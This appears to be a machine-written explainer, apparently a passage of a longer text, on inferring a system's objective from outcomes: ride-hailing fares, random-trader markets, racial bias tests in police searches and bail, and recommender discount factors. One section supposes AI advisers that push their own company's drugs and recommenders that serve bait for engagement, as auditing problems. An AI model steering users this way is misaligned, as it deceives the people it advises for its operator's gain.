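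Suppose a ride-hailing company's software sets the fares. Drivers receive $30 for each hour with a passenger and are busy 60% of the time, so they earn $30 × 0.6 = $18 per hour of work. The software then raises fares by 20%. At first, drivers earn $36 × 0.6 = $21.60. But the higher pay attracts more hours of driving and the higher fares put off some passengers, so drivers spend more time waiting. Once they are busy only half the time, they earn $36 × 0.5 = $18 again.

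More generally, if drivers can earn w per hour elsewhere and receive p per busy hour, the share of time they are busy, x, settles where px = w. A higher p lowers x and leaves px unchanged. A platform designed to help drivers might raise fares, while one designed without regard for them might not. In the long run, drivers earn $18 an hour on both, so an auditor who looks only at hourly earnings can't tell the platforms apart.

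### Uber's fare changes

*Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) tracks this adjustment in Uber's records for 36 US cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. It measures each city's base fare as the price of a six-mile, 16-minute trip without surge pricing. Surge pricing is the multiplier Uber applies when demand exceeds supply. Uber changed the base fare several times in every city and cut it sharply in many cities in January 2015 and January 2016. Hours worked include all the time drivers were available for trips, and utilisation is the share of those hours spent with passengers.

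The researchers compared each city before and after a fare change with cities whose fares didn't change at the same time. Their regression allowed for lasting differences between cities, a steady trend in each city, and anything that affected all cities in a given week. In a second version, they traced the effects week by week, from 15 weeks before a change to 25 weeks after. They describe the results as effects of fare increases, but they also used fare cuts, which they found had similar effects in the opposite direction.

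In the first week after a 10% fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6%, but by the eighth week the gain had fallen to about 1%. The long-run estimate was 0.7%, with a margin of error that included zero. Utilisation fell by about 7% and the average surge multiplier by about 2%. Multiplying the three changes gives 1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 = 1.003, so lower utilisation and surge offset almost all of the fare increase.

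Passengers waited about 6% less because, with more idle cars, the nearest one was closer. They still spent about 2.5% fewer hours travelling, so Hall and colleagues infer that the shorter waits didn't make up for the higher price. Utilisation is passenger hours divided by hours worked, so these figures imply that drivers worked about 5% more hours.

Uber chose when to change fares, so the cities it picked might have been heading for a change in earnings anyway. Hall and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks before fare changes, and their results held when they allowed for seasonal differences, local unemployment and Uber's market share. They disclose that Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and that Horton's spouse had been both. Uber had an interest in the finding that fare cuts leave hourly earnings about the same. Under the research contract, no outside party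 reviewed the manuscript in advance, but it is a working paper without peer review.

In a 2017 draft, *Labor Market Equilibration*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle studied 43 cities over much of the same period and also found that hourly earnings returned to their old level within about eight weeks. But in that draft, a fare increase reduced the total hours drivers worked, and the researchers concluded that fare cuts had made driving for Uber a better deal. In the 2023 version, hours rose after a fare increase, and they concluded that fare increases made drivers better off.

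Drivers can gain even when their hourly earnings don't change, because waiting costs them less in fuel and wear than driving. Suppose a busy hour costs a driver $5 more than an idle one. In the example above, the driver keeps $25 × 0.6 = $15 per hour before the fare increase and $31 × 0.5 = $15.50 afterward, although earnings before costs are $18 both times. Strictly, free entry fixes hourly earnings after costs, which earnings before costs only approximate.

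### A pay guarantee at Lyft

A more recent study of Lyft seems to contradict the Uber result. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in some markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after external fees such as government charges. It also began showing them how it split the payment for each ride. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) analysed about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets that got the policy three months later. Drivers came under the policy by completing a trip in the Los Angeles market, so the researchers could compare drivers already covered with similar drivers who weren't yet.

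Over 12 weeks, the policy increased drivers' hours by between 8.6% and 33.3%, depending on the method. Utilisation rose by 4 to 12 percentage points. Hourly earnings rose by between 18% and 75% according to the paper's table, though its text gives a maximum of 80.6%. The effects were largest at the start and tapered off, but were still positive at the end.

However, Li and colleagues couldn't see when drivers were waiting for a request, so they counted only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. This measure leaves out waiting time, which increased in the Uber study. Suppose that drivers in the earlier example spend 72% of their time on accepted trips, including the drive to the pickup, before the fare increase and 60% afterward. Their measured earnings rise from $18/0.72 = $25 an hour to $18/0.60 = $30, although they still earn $18 for each hour they are available.

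The data also appear to count hourly earnings as zero in weeks when a driver didn't work, so part of the measured rise may come from drivers working in more weeks. Drivers joined by completing a trip, so everyone who joined was working that week. The lowest estimates, 8.6% for hours and 18% for hourly earnings, come from 1,335 drivers who had previously worked only in Los Angeles and joined at the launch. These drivers were compared with their own results a year earlier, which avoids some of this problem.

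The policies also differed in that Lyft's guarantee increased the drivers' share without itself raising the price to passengers. The number of people opening the app rose by about 3%, so demand grew along with the supply of drivers. If drivers were still arriving after 12 weeks, hourly earnings could have kept falling. Lyft supplied the data but didn't pay the researchers. Their results don't show that a platform can keep earnings above the market rate when entry is free, because they leave out the time drivers spend waiting for passengers, and entry would lower hourly earnings by lengthening those waits.

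### Markets of random traders

Some market outcomes would be the same even if the participants weren't pursuing anything. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) cites an early example from the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that people choosing at random among the things they can afford still buy less of a good when its price rises. If shoppers with $12 each divide it randomly between two goods, they spend an average of $6 on each, which buys six units at $1 but only three at $2. A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore not evidence that buyers are choosing what they like best.

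Sunder and Dan Gode extended the idea in 1993 to the double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. They had 12 programs trade with one another. Each seller program asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer program bid a random amount between zero and the item's value to it. The programs had no memory and weren't designed to make a profit, but these limits kept them from proposing a price at which they would lose money.

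Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the random programs' prices ended up near that range. The programs also captured around 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same share as a group of mostly MBA students with the same costs and values. Gode and Sunder were so sure a software bug had caused this result that they spent months looking for it.

The source of the gains helps explain this result. If a buyer values an item at $100 and a seller can supply it for $60, their trade creates $40 of gains, and any price between the two only determines how they split it. The ban on losses prevents every trade that would destroy value, and buyers with high values tend to bid more, so they usually trade before those with low values. Some gains can still be lost. In a simple model with one ideal trade and an unlimited number of less suitable traders who might prevent it,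 the expected gains fell as low as about 80% of the maximum.

*The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) tested a related model with random orders on London Stock Exchange data and suggested that market rules can matter more than traders' strategies. Critics of Gode and Sunder dispute how much of their result comes from the rules. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat) points out that an exchange can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but can't stop them from paying more than the item is worth to them, because that value is private. The ban on losses is therefore an assumption about the traders, and random programs without it didn't trade efficiently.

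Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the prices converged. Within a trading period, the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.74 for programs that used past bids and asks to estimate which offers others would accept, and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can be far from the prediction when supply and demand are asymmetric. But the evidence on people is mixed. In one set of classroom experiments, presented at *The Second Conference on Zero/Minimal Intelligence Agents* (2021), random trading explained prices better than a learning model did, but explained efficiency less well.

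An auditor who finds that a market of trading programs is 99% efficient has therefore learned little about the programs, except perhaps that they avoid losses. Price variation is more informative, because it differed by a factor of five between programs that learned and programs that didn't. The argument doesn't cover objectives that involve accepting losses, such as selling below cost to drive out a rival.

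### Good advice from biased advisers

Competition can also ensure a good outcome. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first released in September 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues study a user who can choose among AI models that all have the wrong objectives. One example is a doctor whose AI advisers each favour a particular company's drugs.

Suppose two companies make the only two drugs for an illness, and half the patients do better on each. The right drug is worth 8 points to a patient and the wrong one 4. Each company cares about patients' health as much as the doctor does, but also gains 6 points whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. If company A's adviser has no competitor, the company does best when the adviser always recommends drug A. The company then averages 12 points per patient, 6 from health and 6 from prescriptions, compared with 8 + 3 = 11 for honest advice.

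Now company B enters with its own adviser. B gets only 6 points per patient while the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone. If B offers honest advice, the doctor will switch to its adviser and B will get 11. So prescribing drug A to every patient is no longer an equilibrium. The companies' biases cancel out, since the average of their payoffs is the patient's health plus 3, whichever drug the doctor prescribes.

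Collina and colleagues generalise this. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i. Their condition is that some non-negative weights wᵢ and a constant c satisfy

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In the example, both weights are 1/2, c is −3 and ε is zero. If the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one, every equilibrium gives the user within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would provide.

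Suppose the user is getting less than an aligned model would provide. Any provider could then win the user by offering what an aligned model would offer. If no provider wants to, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one, so the weighted average of their payoffs must be at least as high under the current outcome. That average is within ε of the user's payoff for each outcome, so the user is at most 2ε worse off than with an aligned model. Collina and colleagues prove similar results for users who consult every model, under further assumptions about what users can learn from the models.

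The guarantee is weak if all the providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose some patients would do best with no drug. The companies' average payoff is then health plus 3 if the doctor prescribes a drug, and health alone if the doctor doesn't. With equal weights, the best constant is −1.5, which makes ε 1.5. The theorem therefore allows the doctor to end up as much as 3 points short. Similarly, competition between feeds won't remove a bias toward longer sessions if every platform profits from them. The theory also takes the providers' objectives as given, whereas El and Zou's experiment showed that training on what wins customers can change a model.

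Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of imperfect models come closer to a target than any single model does. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios, then had it judge them again under 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best combination of the reworded versions with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. For average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did worse than the best single model on films, so the improvement there depended on the weights. In opinion surveys, combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model.

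These tests show that meeting the condition is easier than aligning one model, but they don't show that ε is small. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and states, while the tests measured average squared error. For the moral scenarios, the target was a language model's judgement. In a separate simulation of small games with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second provider helped significantly in most cases. But the simulation calculated equilibria and did not test deployed models against each other. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may not reach equilibrium and that users may not interpret advice correctly.

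An auditor can't conclude from honest advice that the adviser has an honest objective. If company A left the market, B would have the same reason to push its own drug as A once had, and patients' average benefit would fall from 8 to 6.

### Which quantities still move

Before using an outcome as evidence, the auditor can work out what it would be under each rival objective once entry has finished. The table shows the results for ride-hailing.

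| Quantity | Does free entry fix it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' hourly earnings | Yes, approximately | What drivers could earn elsewhere |
| Utilisation | No | Whether the platform chose high or low fares |
| Passengers' waiting times | No | What passengers get in return for higher fares |
| Hours worked and hours travelled | No | Whether a fare change helped drivers or passengers |
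| Speed at which earnings return | No | How easily drivers can enter or leave |

Hours worked and hours travelled are the most useful outcomes for inferring a platform's objective. In Hall and colleagues' model, raising a very low fare increases both, because passengers value the shorter waits more than the extra money they pay. Raising a very high fare reduces both. Between these extremes, raising the fare makes drivers work more and passengers travel less. A platform that cared only about drivers would raise fares until hours worked stopped growing, and one that cared only about passengers would choose the fare at which they travelled most. In the 2023 results, higher fares increased hours worked and reduced hours travelled, so by this test Uber was doing neither.

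Uber's commission is a share of passengers' total spending, which rises by about 5% after a 10% fare increase on the 2023 figures (1.10 × 0.98 × 0.975 = 1.051). A platform that wanted only to maximise its current commission would therefore have raised fares, but Uber mostly cut them. It may have wanted to grow, to undercut Lyft or to help passengers. In the 2017 draft, however, utilisation falls by 8% and hours worked also fall. Total spending would then fall slightly after a fare increase, so cutting fares would have suited a platform that cared only about current commission.

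The auditor also needs to check that entry is free. If a city capped drivers' hours, earnings would return to $18 after a 20% fare increase only if the higher fares drove away enough passengers. Under such a cap, drivers' earnings would depend on the fares the platform chose and could be evidence of its objective.

Even where entry is free, it takes time. Uber drivers needed about two months, but Hall and colleagues cite a study of US estate agents in which the adjustment took place over ten years. The agents earned a fixed percentage of house prices, yet higher prices didn't raise their earnings in the long run, because more agents entered and each sold fewer houses. Until entry is complete, earnings partly reflect what the platform did, so the auditor needs to know how quickly people enter a market to judge whether its earnings data are informative.

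## Testing a decision-maker's motive by comparing results across groups

Free entry can make drivers' earnings the same whatever a platform's objective. But the results of individual decisions, such as whether a search finds drugs or a borrower repays a loan, may still reveal the standard used to make those decisions. In 1957 Gary Becker proposed using such results to test whether a decision-maker is prejudiced, and economists have used and debated his method ever since.

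### Becker's outcome test

Suppose police officers search Black drivers' cars more often than white drivers'. One possible motive is taste-based discrimination, or animus, where officers are willing to search Black drivers on weaker evidence. Another is statistical discrimination, where officers apply the same standard of evidence to everyone but use race to estimate how likely a driver is to carry contraband. US law bars this in most searches. Or the officers may ignore race and respond to evidence that researchers can't see.

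Search rates alone don't distinguish these explanations, so Becker looked at how often the decisions succeed. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) quotes him as saying that a prejudiced decision-maker "must act as if he were willing to pay something". Officers who search Black drivers on weaker evidence waste more searches on them, because they find contraband less often. A bank that demands more of Black applicants loses business by turning away people who would have repaid, and the Black borrowers it accepts repay more often than its white borrowers. The outcome test compares these success rates, which researchers call hit rates when the decisions are searches.

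### Borderline cases and average cases

Becker's argument is about the borderline driver, whom an officer is only just willing to search. Researchers usually see only the average result over everyone searched. The gap between the two is called inframarginality, and it can suggest bias where there is none or hide bias that exists. In the table, each group consists of two halves with different risks of carrying contraband, and officers can tell the halves apart.

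| Example | Group | Risk in each half | Officers search above | Who is searched | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A | 5% and 75% | 30% | Riskier half | 75% |
| False alarm | B | 5% and 50% | 30% | Riskier half | 50% |
| Missed bias | A | 20% and 80% | 10% | Everyone | 50% |
| Missed bias | B | 5% and 50% | 30% | Riskier half | 50% |

In the first example, officers treat both groups alike, but group B's lower hit rate looks like prejudice against that group. Any single threshold between 5% and 50% gives the same result. In the second example, officers search group A on much weaker evidence, yet the hit rates are equal.

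The search rates don't reveal the bias in the second example either. Officers search all of group A and half of group B, but they would search the same drivers if they used a 10% threshold for both groups. The double standard only affects group B drivers with a risk between 10% and 30%, and this example has none.

The problem also arises when risk varies smoothly within each group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives two such cases. In the first, officers search red drivers above a 30% risk and blue drivers above 35%, so red drivers are treated worse. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue, so blue drivers are treated worse. In both cases officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while for blue drivers the figures are 64% and 44%. The cases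 are therefore observationally equivalent to anyone who has only these rates. They differ in how widely the blue drivers' risks are spread, which outsiders can't observe.

### Letting drivers respond

John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued in 2001 that average hit rates can be used in place of marginal ones if drivers respond to the police. Suppose officers think a search is worthwhile if it has at least a 30% chance of success. If people who drive old vans carried contraband 45% of the time, officers would search every old van, and drivers would no longer have reason to carry contraband in one. If the rate fell below 30%, officers would stop searching old vans, and drivers would have reason to carry contraband in them again. In equilibrium, the rate is 30% for old vans and for every other kind of vehicle that officers sometimes search, so the average search has the same chance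 of success as the borderline one. If officers were willing to search Black drivers at a 20% chance of success, the hit rate for Black drivers would settle at 20%.

Unlike in the ride-hailing example, people's responses make the outcome informative here, because the hit rate depends on the officers' standard and not on how much drivers gain from carrying contraband. But this only works if drivers know how likely they are to be searched and act on it, which critics cited by Simoiu and colleagues consider a strong assumption. The assumption might be reasonable for professional fraudsters who probe a payment filter every day, but it is much less so for loan applicants, since few people choose their chance of losing their job according to a bank's lending policy.

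### Estimating the thresholds directly

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the thresholds themselves. Their threshold test assumes that an officer sees each driver's true probability of carrying contraband, searches if it exceeds the threshold for that driver's race in that police department, and then finds contraband with that probability. The test models these probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 defined by two numbers, one for the average risk and one for the spread.

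Each racial group in each department therefore has three unknowns (average risk, spread and threshold), but the data include only two rates for it, a search rate and a hit rate. The model therefore assumes that the average and the spread each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. With four groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates. With only two groups, it would leave 402 unknowns and 400 rates, and the researchers' prior assumptions would have to determine what the data could not. If the difference in risk between groups varies from department to department, some of that variation may wrongly appear in the results as differences in the officers' thresholds.

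Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three points, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimates thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers.

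Simoiu and colleagues favour the threshold test here. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to end in a search because an officer saw suspected contraband, and searches of that kind succeed 52% of the time. This would explain how a low threshold could occur alongside a high hit rate. They also note that the threshold test agrees with the search rates, but this is weaker support because search rates can mislead too.

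The gap in search thresholds between Black and white drivers persisted when they split the data by year, time of day, age and gender, and when they counted only searches based on probable cause. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found little difference in thresholds, as expected. The fitted model also reproduces the search rates almost perfectly, but so would an observationally equivalent model. They couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when searching Black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold.

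*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) later cut the method's fitting time from hours to minutes by replacing the beta distribution with one that is easier to compute. The method still requires an assumption about the shape of the risk distribution, though a different one.

### Finding the marginal cases

Researchers can avoid assuming a shape if something random moves the threshold. Many courts assign defendants to bail judges more or less by chance, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 21 of them miss a court date or are arrested again before trial. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100 comparable defendants, and 25 of them do. The ten extra releases led to four extra cases of misconduct, so the misconduct rate among marginal defendants is 40%. The researcher repeats the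 calculation for each race and compares the results.

This works if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus some others. If the two judges rank defendants differently, the extra misconduct may come from people neither judge considers borderline.

Canay and colleagues asked what the researcher would learn about a judge's motive even if the marginal outcomes were known perfectly. In their model, a judge releases a defendant of race r with other characteristics v if

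risk(r, v) ≤ c(r, v) + λ(r, v) + β(r, v)

The left side is the defendant's true risk of misconduct, and the right side is the highest risk the judge will accept. On the right, c is the harm the judge thinks detention would do, such as a lost job; λ reflects errors in predicting or measuring misconduct; and β is the judge's taste for releasing people of that kind.

Suppose a white defendant with v past convictions has a risk of 20 + 5v per cent, and a Black defendant with the same record has a risk of 10 + 5v per cent. The following judges make identical decisions.

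| Judge | Highest risk accepted | What would change the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh on records | 60% minus 5 points per conviction, for everyone | Telling the judge to use records only to predict risk |
| Prejudiced | 40% for white defendants, 35% for Black defendants | Enforcing one standard |
| Mistaken | 40% for everyone, but the judge overestimates Black defendants' risk by 5 points | Accurate risk estimates |

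Each judge releases white defendants with up to four convictions and Black defendants with up to five. The marginal white defendant has a 40% risk and the marginal Black defendant a 35% risk, so the marginal outcome test indicates that every judge is biased against Black defendants. But the first judge accepts the same risk from any two people with the same record. The test would give the same result even if both groups had the same mix of records.

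Canay and colleagues prove that if the highest risk a judge accepts can vary freely with v, marginal outcomes may differ when the judge is unbiased, match when the judge is biased, or point to bias against the wrong group. The test is logically valid if that limit depends only on the judge, the defendant's race, and anything else the researcher can observe and control for. This condition excludes the judge who is harsh on records, but it doesn't separate the prejudiced judge from the mistaken one, because c, λ and β still affect the limit only through their sum.

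In *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, Hull (2021) argues that the test is more useful than this suggests. He defines an unbiased judge as one who accurately predicts misconduct from race and whatever else the judge notices, and who applies the same standard to every prediction. If marginal outcomes differ by race, the judge does not meet this definition. The researcher needs to assume only that the judge ranks defendants in some order and releases those above a cut-off.

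All three judges in the table fail by Hull's definition, including the one who is harsh on records, because a bail judge's job is to predict misconduct, not to punish old crimes. Under his definition, the test can also clear some judges whom it can't clear under Canay and colleagues' analysis. A judge who overlooks part of a defendant's file, but applies one standard to accurate predictions from the rest, will have equal marginal outcomes. In Canay and colleagues' model, the overlooked information makes the accepted risk vary with v, so the test is uninformative.

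Hull shows that researchers can learn more by observing how the risk of those released changes as a judge becomes more lenient. A judge who predicts accurately releases the safest people first, so each further release should be riskier than the last. If risk doesn't rise, neither prejudice combined with accurate predictions nor accurate statistical discrimination can explain the decisions. But in the table, risk rises with each conviction for all three judges, so this check wouldn't tell them apart. Hull accepts that the test can show only that judges act "as if" they had a certain motive.

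Much of this dispute is about the word "bias". Hull's result gives an auditor good reason to investigate a decision-maker who fails the test, but Canay and colleagues' result means the auditor can't choose a remedy from that failure alone. A decision-maker can also pass the test while treating groups differently. Hull cites a study of Texas state troopers who seemed to choose drivers to search more or less at random but searched minority drivers more often, and their marginal outcomes were equal across races.

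### Bail decisions in New York

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) first measured, regardless of motive, how much more often judges released white defendants than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This measure includes harm from accurate statistical discrimination, which the outcome test is designed to ignore.

The study covered 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges worked on a rotating schedule, so defendants who came before the same court at about the same time were assigned a judge more or less at random. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 after adjusting for court and time.

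Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold and colleagues showed that the researcher needs only the average for each race, not the answer for each person. That average could be measured directly if a judge released everybody. No judge does, but some come fairly close, so they plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Their most cautious version puts the average misconduct risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. The table applies these figures to 1,000 defendants of each race, using the unadjusted release rates.

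| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among those who would | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Release rate among those who wouldn't | 86.1% | 82.3% |

White defendants have the advantage in the last two rows, by 6.0 and 3.8 points. Weighting these gaps by how common each kind of defendant is gives an average of about 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues' estimate, which adjusts for court and time, is 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap. Two other ways of extending the trend give 5.4 points. Arnold and colleagues also estimate that 87% of the judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

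The result does not depend heavily on the extrapolation. With white defendants' risk at 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the gap to disappear. If the researchers assume only that somewhere between none and all of the people still detained by judges with a 90% release rate would have committed misconduct, the gap is between 4 and 7 points. Rearrests are a flawed measure of misconduct if the police watch Black defendants more closely, but the gap was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

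Arnold and colleagues could learn about motive only by adding a model of how judges differ in their preferences and in their skill at predicting misconduct. With that model, they found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020) applies a similar method to a machine-learning algorithm trained on New York records to predict misconduct. The algorithm was given no data on race or ethnicity and was set to recommend releasing 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which accounts for 77% of the total gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, resembling a widely used risk assessment tool, produced a similar gap.

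The algorithm had no information about race, so the gap must have come from other characteristics correlated with race. Such a gap is a reason to change a system, but it isn't evidence that the system's objective gives weight to race.

### Testing for prediction mistakes

Better information could help the mistaken judge in the earlier table, but the prejudiced judge would ignore it. Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) offers a test for whether a decision-maker systematically mispredicts outcomes. The test assumes that some characteristic matters to the decision-maker only as evidence of risk (an exclusion restriction).

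Age can serve as that characteristic. A judge who predicts accurately and applies one standard releases only people below a certain risk of misconduct and detains only people above it. So no age group among the released should have a higher misconduct rate than any age group among the detained would have had if released. Suppose that half of the 20-year-olds a judge releases commit misconduct. Out of 100 defendants aged 40, the same judge releases 60, of whom 12 commit misconduct, and detains the other 40.

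A more lenient judge, assigned 100 comparable 40-year-olds, releases 90, of whom 16 commit misconduct. The ten detained might all have committed misconduct too, so at most 26 in each 100 would do so if released. The first judge released 12 such people, so at most 14 of the 40 that judge detained, or 35%, would have committed misconduct. The first judge is therefore releasing young people with a 50% risk while detaining older people with a risk of at most 35%, which no single standard applied to accurate predictions can explain.

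Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the New York City judges he studied made systematic prediction mistakes. This estimate depends heavily on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that judges don't have preferences about age itself, because a judge who simply wanted to spare young people from jail would make the same decisions. The researcher can let a judge's standard for release differ by race, so that prejudice doesn't count as a mistake. But then the test can't detect when a judge overestimates every Black defendant's risk by the same amount, because a stricter standard for Black defendants would lead to the same decisions.

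### When the scores can be read

Software often removes the problem of inframarginality. If a program approves every loan with a predicted default risk of at most 10%, the auditor can check how many applicants who scored just under 10% defaulted. The auditor doesn't need to assume how risk is distributed or find a lenient judge. Hull points out that, for such a rule, the marginal outcome test is the same as checking the score's calibration at the cut-off, meaning whether the same score corresponds to the same actual risk in each group.

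Suppose borrowers from group A with a predicted default risk just under 10% default 10% of the time, while those from group B with the same prediction default 6% of the time. Group B borrowers must therefore be less risky to get a loan, even though the program's code contains only one cut-off. If a person had made these decisions, an auditor couldn't tell whether the difference came from a mistaken prediction or a different standard. In the program, the prediction and the cut-off are separate numbers, so the auditor can see that the prediction is wrong for group B.

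The training records may be the reason, because they include repayment outcomes only for people whom an earlier lender accepted, just as bail records include misconduct only for people whom judges released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. An auditor who wants to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid has the same problem, but can ask the operator to approve a random selection of applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off. Hull describes a similar experiment as the ideal for judges, who would have to agree to be more or less lenient in randomly chosen cases.

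This advantage depends on the score being a prediction of one known result. If the score combines several predictions using weights that someone chose, or includes a penalty for certain applicants, the auditor can no longer use it to separate belief from preference. A language model that answers only "approve" or "refuse" may offer no score, so the auditor would have to infer its motive from its decisions, as with a judge. The auditor can still submit the same application twice with only the applicant's group changed, an experiment that Arnold and colleagues consider infeasible for bail hearings. But that test would miss a gap like the one in their algorithm, which came from characteristics other than group.

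Becker's idea also applies to choosing what to show people. Suppose a recommender is supposed to maximise watch time and shows any clip it predicts people will watch for at least 20 seconds. If angry clips fill the feed only because viewers like them, borderline angry clips and borderline calm ones should both get about 20 seconds. If borderline angry clips get 14 seconds, the recommender loses six seconds of watch time each time it shows one, which is the kind of sacrifice Becker described. Averages could hide this, since angry clips might still average 40 seconds and calm ones 30.

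Such a gap would be evidence that viewers' taste for anger isn't the whole cause, but it wouldn't by itself show that the recommender's objective gives weight to anger. The recommender may overestimate how long people will watch angry clips, which the auditor can check by comparing predicted with actual watch times. Or angry clips may bring viewers back the next day. Watch time doesn't include that benefit, so the auditor would also have to measure return visits.

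## Finding changes in incentives that separate the explanations

The auditor can learn more by watching the system while its circumstances change, as long as the change affects only one possible cause. In the feed example, the share of bait is the sum of the system's own weight on bait (m), the pull of competition (k) and users' taste for bait (u). Three explanations all implied a share of 60%, but their predictions differ once one of these terms drops to zero.

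| Change | Mostly the system (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | Mostly competition (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | Only users (0, 0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rivals close (k = 0) | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| New system with no weight on bait (m = 0) | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Users with no taste for bait (u = 0) | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The closure of all rivals would separate the three explanations, but a change of users would not separate the first two, however carefully the auditor measured its effects. It is therefore useful to work out the predictions before collecting data.

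The comparison fails if something else changes at the same time. Suppose the system is the main cause, so the share should fall to 50% when the rivals close. If the operator retrains the model that month and m drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the share falls to 20%, and the auditor wrongly concludes that competition was the main cause. The mix of users may also change, because people arriving from a closed rival may like bait more than existing users do. Data from a second country where the rivals stayed open would help. If the same retraining lowered the share there by 30 points, the auditor can subtract those from the 40-point fall in the first country and attribute the remaining 10 points to competition.

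### Same payoff now, different future

Similar reasoning can show whether a system cares about the future. Abbring and Daljord use an exclusion restriction to compare situations where an agent's immediate payoff is the same but its future prospects differ. One of their examples is an American drug insurance scheme under which patients paid 25% of their costs until the year's total reached $2,510, then paid the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who thinks only about today's price cuts back after passing $2,510, while one who looks ahead cuts back earlier, when the price is still 25%.

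For a recommender, the last post before a user closes their account could serve the same purpose. Two rewards described earlier both produced a bait share of 73%. Reward 1 gave the system 1 for each bait post. Reward 2 gave it 0.1 for each bait post and 1 for each period in which the user was hooked. The last post can't earn any later reward, so its bait share stays at 73% under Reward 1 but falls to 52% under Reward 2. This difference appears only if the system receives the closing date. Without that date, it will show bait 73% of the time under either reward.

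Under Reward 2, the auditor would learn that 0.9 of bait's total advantage of 1 comes from future rewards. The auditor still couldn't determine the discount factor, because a less patient system that earned more from hooked users would behave identically. But the auditor could use the log to rule out the convention of setting the payoff for useful posts to zero. Under that convention, calm and hooked users are worth the same on the last post, so the bait share on the post before it should be 52%. The share in the log would be 73%, which no discount factor can explain.

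Even with an exclusion restriction and that convention, several discount factors may fit. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices exactly. An agent may respond weakly to its prospects because it heavily discounts a large difference in them, or because the difference is small. The size of that difference depends on the discount factor, so the equation can have more than one solution.

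Only a limited number of discount factors fit if the effects of a choice wear off. Suppose that, whatever the system does now, taking the reference action for the next ρ periods leads to the same distribution of states. Then at most ρ discount factors fit, if the two situations differ enough in what follows. In a feed where one useful post always calms the user, ρ is 1, so only one discount factor fits.

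Hao and colleagues bounded farmers' discount factors by assuming that payoffs rise with profitability. They show that such assumptions can work without setting any action's payoff to zero. In games between firms, they can identify a separate discount factor for each firm by assuming that rivals are interchangeable and that rivals' past actions don't directly affect today's payoff.

### One reward in two environments

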